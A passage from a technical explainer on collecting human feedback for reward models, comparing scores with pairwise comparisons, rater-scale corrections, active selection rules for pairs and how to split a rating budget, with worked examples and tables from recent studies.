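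Converting scores into winners throws away the size of the gaps, so these error rates don't settle which format is better. Shah and colleagues therefore also used each format to estimate the quantities themselves in three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and a model with normal noise to the scores, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) and the Kendall rank correlation with the true order (higher is better).

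| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced the better order in every task and the lower squared error in two. Scores had a slightly lower squared error for spelling, where the noise in the two formats was similar. But the results varied with the choice of workers, and the difference in squared error was larger than the standard deviation across the 100 draws only for distances. The analysis also gave each format five workers rather than equal time. In the time five people took to count spelling mistakes, about 18 could have compared paragraphs.

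The distance task may exaggerate the weakness of scores. Fitting a model with normal noise amounts to averaging the answers, and a few wild guesses about a distance can badly skew an average of five. Scores from 0 to 4 can't be as far off as a guess in miles, so the gap between scores and comparisons is likely to be smaller for AI outputs.

The paper's theory compares the worst-case error of the two formats when n scores or n comparisons cover d items evenly. With noise of standard deviation σ_c in each score, the squared error per item is

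dσ_c²/n

With noise of standard deviation σ_o in each comparison, it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and B is a known limit on how far any item's quality is from the average. Since d and n appear in the same way in every expression, collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. The noise decides it, along with the range of qualities.

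The bounds are too loose to help choose a format in practice. Because κ is at most 0.25, the upper bound is at least 80dσ_o²/n, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only when σ_c is at least about nine times σ_o. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing.

### What scores add

As the previous section explained, comparisons can't show whether the winner is good enough to use. A reward model trained on them has the same limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises testing such a model on new comparisons, checking its calibration and examining the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its output as an absolute measure of quality.

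Scores also link prompts, which removes the hidden offsets that remain when raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A collector who mostly wants comparisons can get this link by also asking raters to score one of the two answers, which adds only about 15 seconds in the running example.

Scores also show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The Bradley-Terry model infers this from how consistently people choose the same answer, but consistency isn't the same as strength. If two answers are identical except for an obvious typo in one, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, and the model will infer a large difference in reward. If one answer contains a dangerous mistake that is hard to spot, people may split evenly, and the model will infer no difference.

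Raters can also state the strength of a preference as part of a comparison. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay for the better answer in each pair. The raters reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than picking a winner. Training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on the winners with the Bradley-Terry model, which suggests that the winners alone didn't reveal the strength of preference. But amounts of money bring back the problem of scale, because the same amount may express a mild preference from one person and a strong one from another.

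### Correcting for each rater's scale

Raters differ in how lenient they are and in how much of the scale they use. A simple model of this is

score = a + b × quality + noise

where each rater has their own a (leniency) and b (spread). The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score and divide by the standard deviation of their scores. This works if the collector assigns outputs to raters at random. If one rater gets only difficult medical questions and another gets only small talk, subtracting the averages will also remove the real difference in quality. In that case, some outputs have to go to both raters.

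Estimating leniency doesn't take many scores. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of one point, their average over 50 random outputs has a standard error of 0.14 points. Scoring those outputs on one dimension takes about an hour and a half in the running example, and the scores are useful data anyway. Correcting for leniency reduces s, which reduces the advantage of comparisons.

This correction still treats the steps between points as equal. An ordered logit model, like the one in Active Matrix Factorization, can give each rater separate cut-offs between neighbouring scores. It can represent someone who hardly ever gives a 4 but uses 1, 2 and 3 much like everyone else. Estimating the extra cut-offs takes more data, but a hierarchical model can reduce the amount by pulling each rater's cut-offs towards the group's.

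In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues trained a neural network to learn such habits directly. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about their social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 18 of these people to predict how 19 others had answered. Their baseline averaged the available answers and pulled the result towards the typical distribution. The neural network took each person's answer as a separate input, so it could learn, for example, that a mildly negative answer from a harsh person means others will probably answer positively.

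The benefit grew with the number of points on the scale. With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the baseline with 18. With five points it needed 44% fewer people, and with eleven points 54% fewer, because the baseline's averaging uses little of the extra detail. To estimate the share of people who would answer 2 or lower, the baseline uses only whether each answer is above 2, so it treats a 3 and a 5 alike.

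Training the network reduces the saving, because it has to learn from questions that a second group has also answered. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 questions on a five-point scale. With error measures closer to reward modelling, the network needs 29% fewer people. Averaging 20 answers per question takes 200,000 answers, while the network takes 140,000 plus 20,000 for training, an overall saving of 20%.

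Everyone in this study answered every question, which rarely happens when people rate AI outputs. They reported their own attitudes rather than judging text. The researchers derived the coarser answers from the 11-point ones, so the study doesn't show how people answer when they have fewer options.

### Graded comparisons

A comparison can also use a finer scale, with raters saying how much better the winner is. The gain is easy to calculate if the noise is normally distributed, the outputs are evenly matched and the cut-offs between answers are in the best places. The table gives the Fisher information as a share of what the rater's exact impression of the difference would provide.

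| Possible answers | Share of the information |
|---|---|
| 2 (a or b) | 64% |
| 3 (with "about equal") | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |

If a comparison allows only two answers, its noise has to be at least 20% lower than the noise in the difference between two scores to make up for the missing detail. With five possible answers, it only has to be 4% lower. Most of the "one bit" handicap therefore comes from allowing only two answers, not from comparing.

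Under these assumptions, developers who reduce a five-point answer to a win or loss before training discard up to 31% of the information. The loss may be smaller in practice, because raters differ in what they mean by "much better". Kagrecha and colleagues cite robotics studies in which finer-grained answers led to better rewards or reduced the number of questions needed.

### Asking for scores first and comparisons later

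The two formats can also do different jobs in one project. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a method that decides after each answer which format to use next. Its goal is to find the best k of a larger set of items. Each item i has a hidden quality θ_i, and people can either compare two items or give one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a score on a two-point scale:

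P(i beats j) = Φ(β₁(θ_i − θ_j))

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β₀(θ_i − θ₀))

Here θ₀ is the quality at which people give a thumbs-up half the time, and β₁ and β₀ represent the accuracy of the two formats. A collector can set all three from a pilot that measures how often comparisons are right, how often thumbs ratings are right and what share of items get a thumbs-up.

After each answer, the method estimates a cut-off with an expected k items above it. It then calculates the expected loss in quality from shortlisted items that belong below the cut-off and unlisted items that belong above it, and picks the question that should reduce this loss most per unit of cost. Near the end of the budget, it instead picks the question most likely to improve the shortlist immediately.

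A simpler rule that reduced the total uncertainty about quality would result in too many thumbs ratings. A thumbs-up gives some information about the average quality of all the items, and learning that average reduces the uncertainty about each item without changing their order. Goldberger and Rudi designed their measure of loss to exclude uncertainty about this average.

The only tests of the method were simulations, with 10 to 160 items and enough budget for four thumbs-up-or-down ratings per item. These ratings were right 75% of the time, and comparisons were right 85% of the time. The method typically began by rating nearly all the items and ended by comparing those near the cut-off. Using only ratings lost 1.3 to 16 times as much quality as the method did, because a thumbs up or down can't separate items that are all clearly good.

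Comparisons alone did about as well as a mixture of comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings when one comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When a comparison used as much as three ratings, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. In the running example, a comparison takes 195 seconds and a rating takes 105, a ratio of 1.9, so mixing the formats might not help much.

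A fixed plan that spends half the budget on thumbs and the rest on comparisons may be good enough. It did worse than the flexible method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, though the method still chose the items under the fixed plan. Sending questions out in batches reduces the flexible method's benefit. Compared with choosing after every answer, the loss was 5% to 8% higher with 32 batches and 31% to 145% higher with four.

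Raters with different standards did little harm in the simulations. Results suffered more when people were more accurate than the method assumed, because the method became overconfident about the first items to get several thumbs-up. The loss was then 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160. The simulated people otherwise behaved as the method assumes. Choosing the best few items is also easier than training a reward model, which has to judge bad outputs as well.

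### Training a reward model on each format

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tests six types of simulated feedback, including scores from 1 to 10 and comparisons, for training reward models on ten tasks, mostly robot movement and driving. Other types matched or beat comparisons in many of the tasks, and the two best overall were judgements about groups of similar situations. Averaging the predictions of the reward models for all six types did as well as the best single type in one task but no better than the average type in another.

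Metz and colleagues computed all the feedback from the same true reward and added noise on a comparable scale, so their experiment can't test whether people are more consistent when they compare. It does show that comparisons have no inherent advantage for training. They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained system performed, so a feedback format that gives more precise rewards may not produce a better system.

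*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that trains on scores without assuming that the points on the rating scale are equally spaced. R4 takes one output with each possible score, ranks these outputs by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between rank and score. Suppose three outputs have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and predicted rewards of 0.2, 5 and 4. Their ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the last two rewards were swapped, the loss would be zero, whatever the size of the gaps between the three rewards. In practice, R4 uses smoothed ranks, because training needs a loss that changes gradually.

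R4 learned significantly faster than an earlier score-based method and three comparison-based ones on three of six simulated robot tasks, and ended with better behaviour on four. Each method got the same number of answers, but every comparison requires watching two clips, so R4 needed half as much viewing as the comparison-based methods. However, the simulated scores contained no errors. R4 also chose its clips and timed its questions differently from the other methods, so scores may not account for the whole advantage.

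Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to score 100 clips in one or both of two tasks. Participants chose their own rating scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 points. R4 again beat the earlier score-based method, and participants rated their workload 2 out of 7 on average. Each reward model learned from one person, so differences between raters' scales didn't matter. No group in the study made comparisons.

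For text, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tests two reward models on a public dataset of comparisons between helpful answers. One was trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other on separate answers labelled good or bad. The model trained on pairs predicted preferences better, but the gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal above 100,000 samples. A collector with 100 hours can't count on the gap becoming so small, because the whole budget in the running example is enough for only about 1,850 comparisons.

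The good and bad labels came from the comparison dataset, so the test measures the effect of removing the pairing, not how people would have scored the answers. Minni and colleagues' study has the opposite limitation: it derived comparisons from scores. A larger version of the test proposed in the previous section would avoid both limitations if it gave each format equal rater time and trained a reward model on each set of answers.

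## Choosing which outputs to compare

In the running example, 100 hours is enough for about 1,850 comparisons, but 2,000 outputs form about two million pairs. Random selection is a good default because random pairs usually connect the outputs well. Active selection has to improve on random selection by enough to justify the extra work.

### Entropy, disagreement and information

Many active rules use several reward models, or several plausible versions of one model. Where their predictions differ, the answers so far haven't settled the matter. Let p₁ to p_M be the chances that M models give output a of beating output b, and let p̄ be the average. Three common rules pick the pair with the highest value of one of these measures:

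- predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- disagreement: the variance of p₁ to p_M
- mutual information: H(p̄) minus the average of H(p₁) to H(p_M)

H is the entropy of a yes/no question, as before. Mutual information leaves out the expected noise, so it measures what the answer would reveal about which model is right. Here are some examples with two models:

| Predictions | Average | Entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
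|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.008 | 0.02 bits |
| 0.81 and 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.008 | 0.08 bits |

The first two pairs have the same entropy, but only the second is worth asking about. Both models predict an even split on the first pair, so neither answer would favour one model over the other. On the second pair, a win for output a would make one model nine times as plausible as the other.

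Disagreement distinguishes these two pairs but not the last two, which have the same variance. The last pair still provides more than three times as much information as the one above it, because if the favourite loses, the model that gave it a 99% chance is almost certainly wrong.

### Spreading comparisons across features

Comparing two nearly identical outputs reveals little about what people want, even though the outputs are evenly matched. A reward model's final layer gives each feature of an output a weight and adds up the results. If the features of two outputs differ by a vector d, and p is the probability that a rater prefers the first output, comparing them adds p(1 − p) × ddᵀ to the Fisher information matrix for the weights. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of this matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller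 region of possible weights still fits the answers.

Suppose there are two features with estimated weights of 1 and 0.5, and earlier comparisons have provided information of 10 about the first weight and 1 about the second. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. One more comparison would change it as follows:

| Pair | Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Chance that the first output wins | New determinant |
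|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.1 | −0.2 | 50% | 10.1 |
| Differs only in feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 10.2 |
| Trade-off | 1 | −2 | 50% | 20.3 |
| Differs only in feature 2 | 0 | 3 | 82% | 23.4 |

The last pair is the most useful, even though its winner is the easiest to predict, because it tests the weight that the collector knows least about. If outputs can differ by any amount on a single feature, a comparison provides the most information about that feature's weight when the likelier winner has a 92% chance of winning. Evenly matched pairs are still best for measuring the difference between two particular rewards, as in the earlier examples.

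Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the final layer of neural reward models. Thousands of pairs can form too many batches to check, so the method estimates how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall without each pair and chooses the pairs with the largest effect. Because each pair is scored only once, the batch can include near-duplicates.

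They tested eight selection rules, including random selection, on outputs from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten outputs each, had each rule select 125 to 1,000 pairs, and retrained the reward model on the answers. They then measured how well it ranked 500 outputs per test prompt and how good its top choice was.

D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, whether or not it counted information from earlier rounds. A similar rule that spread comparisons across features but ignored the predicted chance of winning did worse, so both parts of the formula seem to matter. D-optimal design did better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. But existing reward models supplied all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work with human raters.

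### Comparing answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair answers to different prompts. This usually made every rule more efficient, and it helped the entropy rule the most, probably because two evenly matched answers to one prompt are often nearly the same, while evenly matched answers to different prompts can have very different features.

People may find it much harder to compare outputs from different prompts. The reward models in the experiment could compare a poem with a tax answer because they scored each one, but a person would have to decide what it means for one to be better than the other. The reward models' comparisons may not be meaningful either, because if the models learned only from pairs that shared a prompt, their choices partly reflect the hidden offsets between prompts.

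A collector could try a few dozen of these comparisons and check whether raters agree. If they don't, the collector could link prompts by scoring some of the outputs instead.

### Rules that look for strong outputs

Other rules come from dueling bandits, a family of methods that find the best option by comparing pairs, mostly of good options. Favoring good options makes sense for a search engine, because bad results hurt its users, but a rater can read a bad answer without being harmed.

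Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested three existing bandit methods and introduced two rules that instead look for large gaps in quality. To see how the rules differ, suppose a prompt has four outputs with these estimated rewards and plausible ranges:

| Output | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
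| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The rules would choose these pairs:

| Rule | What it looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | A chance of winning close to 50% | A and B |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best output in each of two random draws of plausible rewards | Usually A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The output with the best worst case, and its toughest rival | A and B |
| InfoMax | The widest range of plausible chances | B and C |
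| DeltaUCB (new) | The highest plausible chance that one output wins | A and D |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (new) | The best output in one random draw and the worst in another | Usually A and D |

InfoMax comes from the bandit literature but ignores how good the outputs are. It picks B and C to compare because B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 33% to 99%.

### Training a reward model or a policy

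The best pair to compare depends on how the developer will use the answer. A reward model has to predict people's judgements of many outputs, so it benefits from comparisons that resolve its uncertainty. The language model being trained, called the policy, has to learn to produce better outputs.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the pairs themselves, making each winner more likely and each loser less likely. If a rater compares A with B, training makes one of two good answers less likely, and nearly half the time it will be the better one. The result of comparing A with D is predictable, but training on that pair reliably makes a good answer more likely and a bad one less likely.

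Melikidze and colleagues measured both effects. For each prompt, 30 language models of varying quality wrote an answer, and each rule chose two of them. An AI judge scored both on four dimensions, and the one with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The researchers used these pairs to train a policy with direct preference optimisation and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points. The policy's improvement is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is measured on RewardBench 2.

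| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random outputs against another of the four | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best of all 30 against the worst | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
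| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Always pairing a large Qwen model with a small one produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. The two bandit rules that favour strong outputs did worse than random selection in both columns. InfoMax did worse than random selection for the policy but about as well for the reward model, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below two points as noise.

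The new rules did well at both tasks, so the two goals don't always conflict. The 92% result may help explain why easy comparisons worked for the reward model. When outputs come from 30 different models, those that differ greatly in quality probably also differ greatly in features.

The savings were much greater for the policy than for the reward model. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 chosen at random. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of roughly a third.

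Part of the new rules' advantage was specific to direct preference optimisation. With two other training methods, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better, but only with large datasets. The new rules were still among the best and needed far fewer comparisons.

Pairing the best output with the worst also takes a lot of rater time if people have to find them. In the running example, a rater would need 52 minutes to score all 30 outputs for one prompt, compared with 195 seconds for a single comparison. The new rules choose the pair using predicted rewards, so a rater reads only those two outputs.

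### The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest reductions so far in the number of comparisons needed. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its method trained a nine-billion-parameter language model as well as standard training did with 200,000. The paper estimates that earlier methods reduced the number by a factor of two to five.

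A simulator made all of these comparisons in place of human raters. It used a reward model that Google had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator gave each output a reward, used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate each output's chance of winning, and drew the winner at random according to those chances. It also determined how often the trained policy beat the original one.

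Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the outputs | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 comparisons | Random two of 16 outputs |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 comparisons | The two of 16 outputs with the greatest disagreement |

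To measure disagreement, they added 100 small neural networks to the reward model and calculated the variance across the networks' predictions. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

The tenfold saving is the difference between the information-directed and offline methods, so it includes the benefit of updating the policy. Comparing the information-directed method with the online one would show the benefit of choosing questions. Asghari and colleagues plot the results of both methods and describe each gain as enormous, but they don't give a separate number for either gain.

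The online method also needed a small change to the training formula, because performance eventually collapsed without it. The information-directed method's reward model had a larger final layer, but this probably isn't why the method did better, because a similar layer didn't help the other methods.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training. They fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extrapolated both curves. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times the 200,000 available for training, so the projection depends on the offline curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

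The simulator also has advantages over a group of raters. Its choices reflect one consistent set of preferences and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model being trained assumes. Asghari and colleagues argue that these choices are still complex, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the model they trained. That makes the simulator's preferences harder to learn, but they still don't conflict as different people's preferences can.

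For a small project, updating the policy often may be more useful than the rule for choosing questions. In the running example, raters would need 1,083 hours to make 20,000 comparisons. With only 1,850 comparisons, the collector could still update the policy 28 times, once per batch of 64, so that raters see outputs from the current policy rather than an older one.

### Where random selection did as well

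Doubts about active selection go back to early work on training from comparisons. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing systems by asking people to compare the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In their tests, this made the results worse on some tasks. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried ensembles for language reward models and found that active selection did no better than random selection.

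Experiments with newer language models haven't settled the question. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AMPLe's developers, tested an active rule while training four policies of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. Each policy learned from comparisons of its own recent outputs. Reward models and AI judges from the GPT-5 family picked the winners.

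Active selection didn't consistently improve how often the trained policy beat the original, but it sometimes prevented large drops in accuracy on general benchmarks. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, to be harmless, random selection lowered its average accuracy on these benchmarks by about 10 points with one reward model and 12 with another, though the results varied widely between runs. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

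Active selection also made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge can answer almost immediately. It matters less if each answer takes a rater more than three minutes, because computing is then a smaller part of the total time.

The result applies to only one active rule, which chose the prompts for which the policy's outputs were hardest to predict, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Neither step measures uncertainty about what people prefer. A policy may write very different poems for the same prompt even if the collector already knows which kind people like. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mutual information or D-optimal design.

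*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested the rules based on entropy, disagreement and mutual information on 12 simulated control tasks. Each reward model started with eight comparisons and received 60 more, which the active methods chose from a pool of 150,000. The researchers used five ways of estimating uncertainty, including their own, PreferenceEKF, which updates its estimate after every answer without retraining on old ones. The table shows how much choosing by mutual information improved a measure of how quickly each model learned to predict the simulated answers.

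| Method of estimating uncertainty | Improvement over random selection |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 |
| Sampling the final layer's weights | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 |

The differences for PreferenceEKF and dropout could be due to chance. Active selection helped the ensemble most, but the ensemble still scored 0.05 lower than PreferenceEKF when both used it. PreferenceEKF with random selection must therefore have beaten the ensemble with active selection by about 0.04. AMPLe and Rubric Response Theory also gained a lot from interpreting answers better, which requires no extra questions.

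Active selection by entropy or disagreement didn't help the two best methods overall, PreferenceEKF and the method that samples final-layer weights. The researchers also trained policies on the reward models that had been trained with mutual information. The policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model, so learning the reward faster didn't lead to better behaviour.

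In the crowdworker test mentioned earlier, where active selection never beat random selection, all five methods also predicted people's answers poorly.

### Why active selection may not help

Poor estimates of uncertainty are one possible cause. Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, and suspected that its members were too similar because they had all started from the same language model. If every member makes the same mistake, they agree, so the collector never asks the question that would correct it.

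To check whether disagreement between reward models is a good basis for choosing questions, a collector can set aside 100 random pairs and have several raters compare each one. If it is, the models should predict the majority's choice less accurately on pairs where the models disagree than on pairs where they agree.

Conflicting preferences can also look like ignorance. Suppose half of all raters nearly always prefer output a to output b, and the other half nearly always prefer b. If each member of an ensemble learns from a different handful of answers, some may predict a 90% chance that a wins and others 10%. The question's mutual information is then 0.53 bits, but the answer mostly reveals which kind of rater was asked. More answers would eventually bring every prediction close to 50%, but by then the collector may have spent much of the budget on questions that raters disagree about.

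This is a plausible reason for the crowdworker result, and the researchers suggest it too. Ordinary mistakes are a less likely reason, because active selection still helped some methods when 5% to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. But the experiment didn't test crowdworkers separately, so other differences between the real and simulated answers could also be responsible. Running active selection on one person's answers at a time would be a better test.

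Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives modern language models so much knowledge that random questions are enough to steer them. Choosing questions helped stronger models less, which fits this explanation, but those models also differ in other ways. Asghari and colleagues started from a pretrained language model and still benefited from choosing questions, so strong pretraining alone doesn't rule out a gain.

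Oh and colleagues also suggest that a policy's own recent outputs are already informative, so choosing among them gains little. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a pool provide 0.5 bits of information each and the rest provide 0.05. A random pair provides 0.095 bits on average, so choosing the best pairs provides about five times as much. If every pair instead provides between 0.08 and 0.12 bits, the best pairs provide only about 20% more than average.

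This could explain why the two 2026 studies of direct preference optimisation disagree. Both tested rules that select for large predicted gaps in reward. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 models of very different quality, and their rules helped a great deal. Oh and colleagues drew all answers from the policy in training, where large gaps are probably rarer. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but an experiment could test this by varying only the number of models that write the answers.

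A collector can estimate the potential gain before asking any questions by calculating the mutual information for every pair in the pool and comparing the highest values with the average. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the models' uncertainty is calibrated, so it makes sense to check that first.

### What theory guarantees

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, developed an active method with a guarantee for predicting the more likely winner of every pair in a fixed pool. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that a known formula such as the Bradley-Terry model converts reward differences into win probabilities, and that no pair is exactly tied.

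They point out that D-optimal design can waste questions because it accounts for how uncertain a difference in reward is but not how far it is from zero. Suppose the plausible differences for one pair run from 1 to 5, and for another from −0.5 to 1.1. The first range is wider, but all of it is above zero, so that pair's winner is already clear and only the second pair needs more evidence.

Zhao and Jun therefore divide the questions among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

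(standard error of the predicted difference in reward) / (size of the true difference)

The true differences are unknown at the start, so their method approximates this division as answers arrive. They prove that the main term in the number of comparisons it needs is close to the minimum for any method, up to a factor that depends on how lopsided the pairs can be. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they didn't reflect how hard a particular set of pairs was. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones in experiments on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

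The guarantee doesn't imply a large gain over random selection. If all the pairs are about equally useful, random selection is already close to the best division. The assumptions are also strict for a language model, whose features change during training, and for raters whose preferences conflict.

Reaching the goal can take many comparisons. If raters compare only one pair, and the two outputs differ in reward by 1, about 20 comparisons are enough to be 95% confident which is better. If the difference is 0.1, it takes about 1,500 comparisons, or more than 80 of the 100 hours. Shared features reduce these numbers, because comparisons of other pairs also help. But a mistake about two almost equally good outputs harms users very little, so a collector may prefer to leave the closest pairs undecided.

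This theory favours close pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues had more success with pairs with large gaps. The two results apply to different goals. Ranking good answers correctly requires comparing some close pairs, but a developer training a policy by direct preference optimisation may do better to avoid them.

### Misleading measures of quality

Active selection can also make results look more reliable than they are. In adaptive comparative judgement, teachers or examiners compare students' work, and software picks each pair based on earlier results, usually matching pieces that seem similar in quality. The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that estimation error doesn't explain. In 2019, Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello reported that adaptive pairing inflates this measure.

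For example, suppose 16 equally good essays are compared in eight pairs, so luck decides the eight winners. The software then selects 72 more comparisons, nearly all between essays with similar results. If only two of these match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and each group wins one, the first-round winners have won nine of the ten comparisons between the groups. A Bradley-Terry model that gives each group a single reward would estimate a difference of log 9, or about 2.2, although the true difference is zero.

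With random pairs, about 38 of the 72 later comparisons would be between the groups. If each group won half of those, the total would be 27 to 19, and the estimated difference would be only 0.35. These comparisons test the first impression, and adaptive pairing mostly stops making them.

Accuracy can also understate how good a reward model is. If a rule picks the pairs that raters find hardest to decide, even a perfect reward model will predict only slightly more than half of their answers, although it would do well on ordinary pairs.

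Choosing one question in ten at random, as described earlier, avoids both problems if the collector measures quality only on those answers. This gives 185 random comparisons in the running example. If the reward model predicts 75% of them correctly, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the collector can detect a large improvement but not a small one.

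## Dividing a budget between people, repeats and AI judges

After choosing what to ask, a collector must decide how many people should answer each question, which people to ask, and whether an AI judge could answer some questions instead.

### A second opinion or a new output

A second opinion on an output reduces the effect of one rater's mistakes on its score. But mistakes also average out across outputs, so it may be better to spend the time on a new one. Suppose outputs differ in quality with variance τ², and each score also contains rater noise with variance σ². If the collector gets m opinions on each of n outputs, the average score has variance

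τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

With N = nm judgements in total, this equals (mτ² + σ²)/N, which is lowest when m is 1. So if outputs are free, judging a new output is always better for estimating average quality than judging the same output again.

Second opinions become worthwhile when new outputs are expensive. If it takes F seconds to obtain an output and t seconds to get an opinion on it, two opinions per output beat one when

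F/t > 2τ²/σ²

In the running example, scoring one dimension takes t = 105 seconds. If τ² and σ² are both 1, getting a second opinion on each output is better than rating more outputs once when a new output takes more than 210 seconds to obtain. The table shows the standard error of the average for a 100-hour budget, first when outputs take no time to obtain and then when an expert spends ten minutes of the budget writing a prompt for each one.

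| Opinions per output | Free outputs | Standard error | Ten-minute outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,429 | 0.024 | 511 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1,714 | 0.030 | 444 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 1,143 | 0.034 | 393 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 686 | 0.042 | 320 | 0.061 |

Getting two opinions on each output is as bad as throwing away a third of the budget when outputs are free, but it helps slightly when they are expensive.

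A collector can estimate both variances by having two randomly chosen raters score each of 50 outputs. The covariance between the two scores estimates τ², and half their average squared difference estimates σ². The extra readings take about an hour and a half.

The same formula applies to training a linear reward model, but τ² then covers only the differences in quality that the model can't predict from the text. The formula doesn't apply to choosing the best of ten particular outputs, because rating other outputs does little to reduce the noise in those ten scores.

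Repeated comparisons are also less informative than new ones. Suppose raters pick the better of two outputs 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. Three answers about three different pairs provide 0.36 bits in total about which outputs are better. Three answers about one pair provide 0.31 bits, or 0.25 if the collector keeps only the majority's choice. For a collector who buys repeats, training on every answer is therefore better than training on only the majority vote.

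### Telling noise from disagreement

Some repeats are necessary because one answer per person can't show whether raters who disagree are nearly indifferent or firmly split. If A beats B in 60% of answers because every rater picks A 60% of the time, a person's two answers will match 52% of the time. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the two answers will nearly always match.

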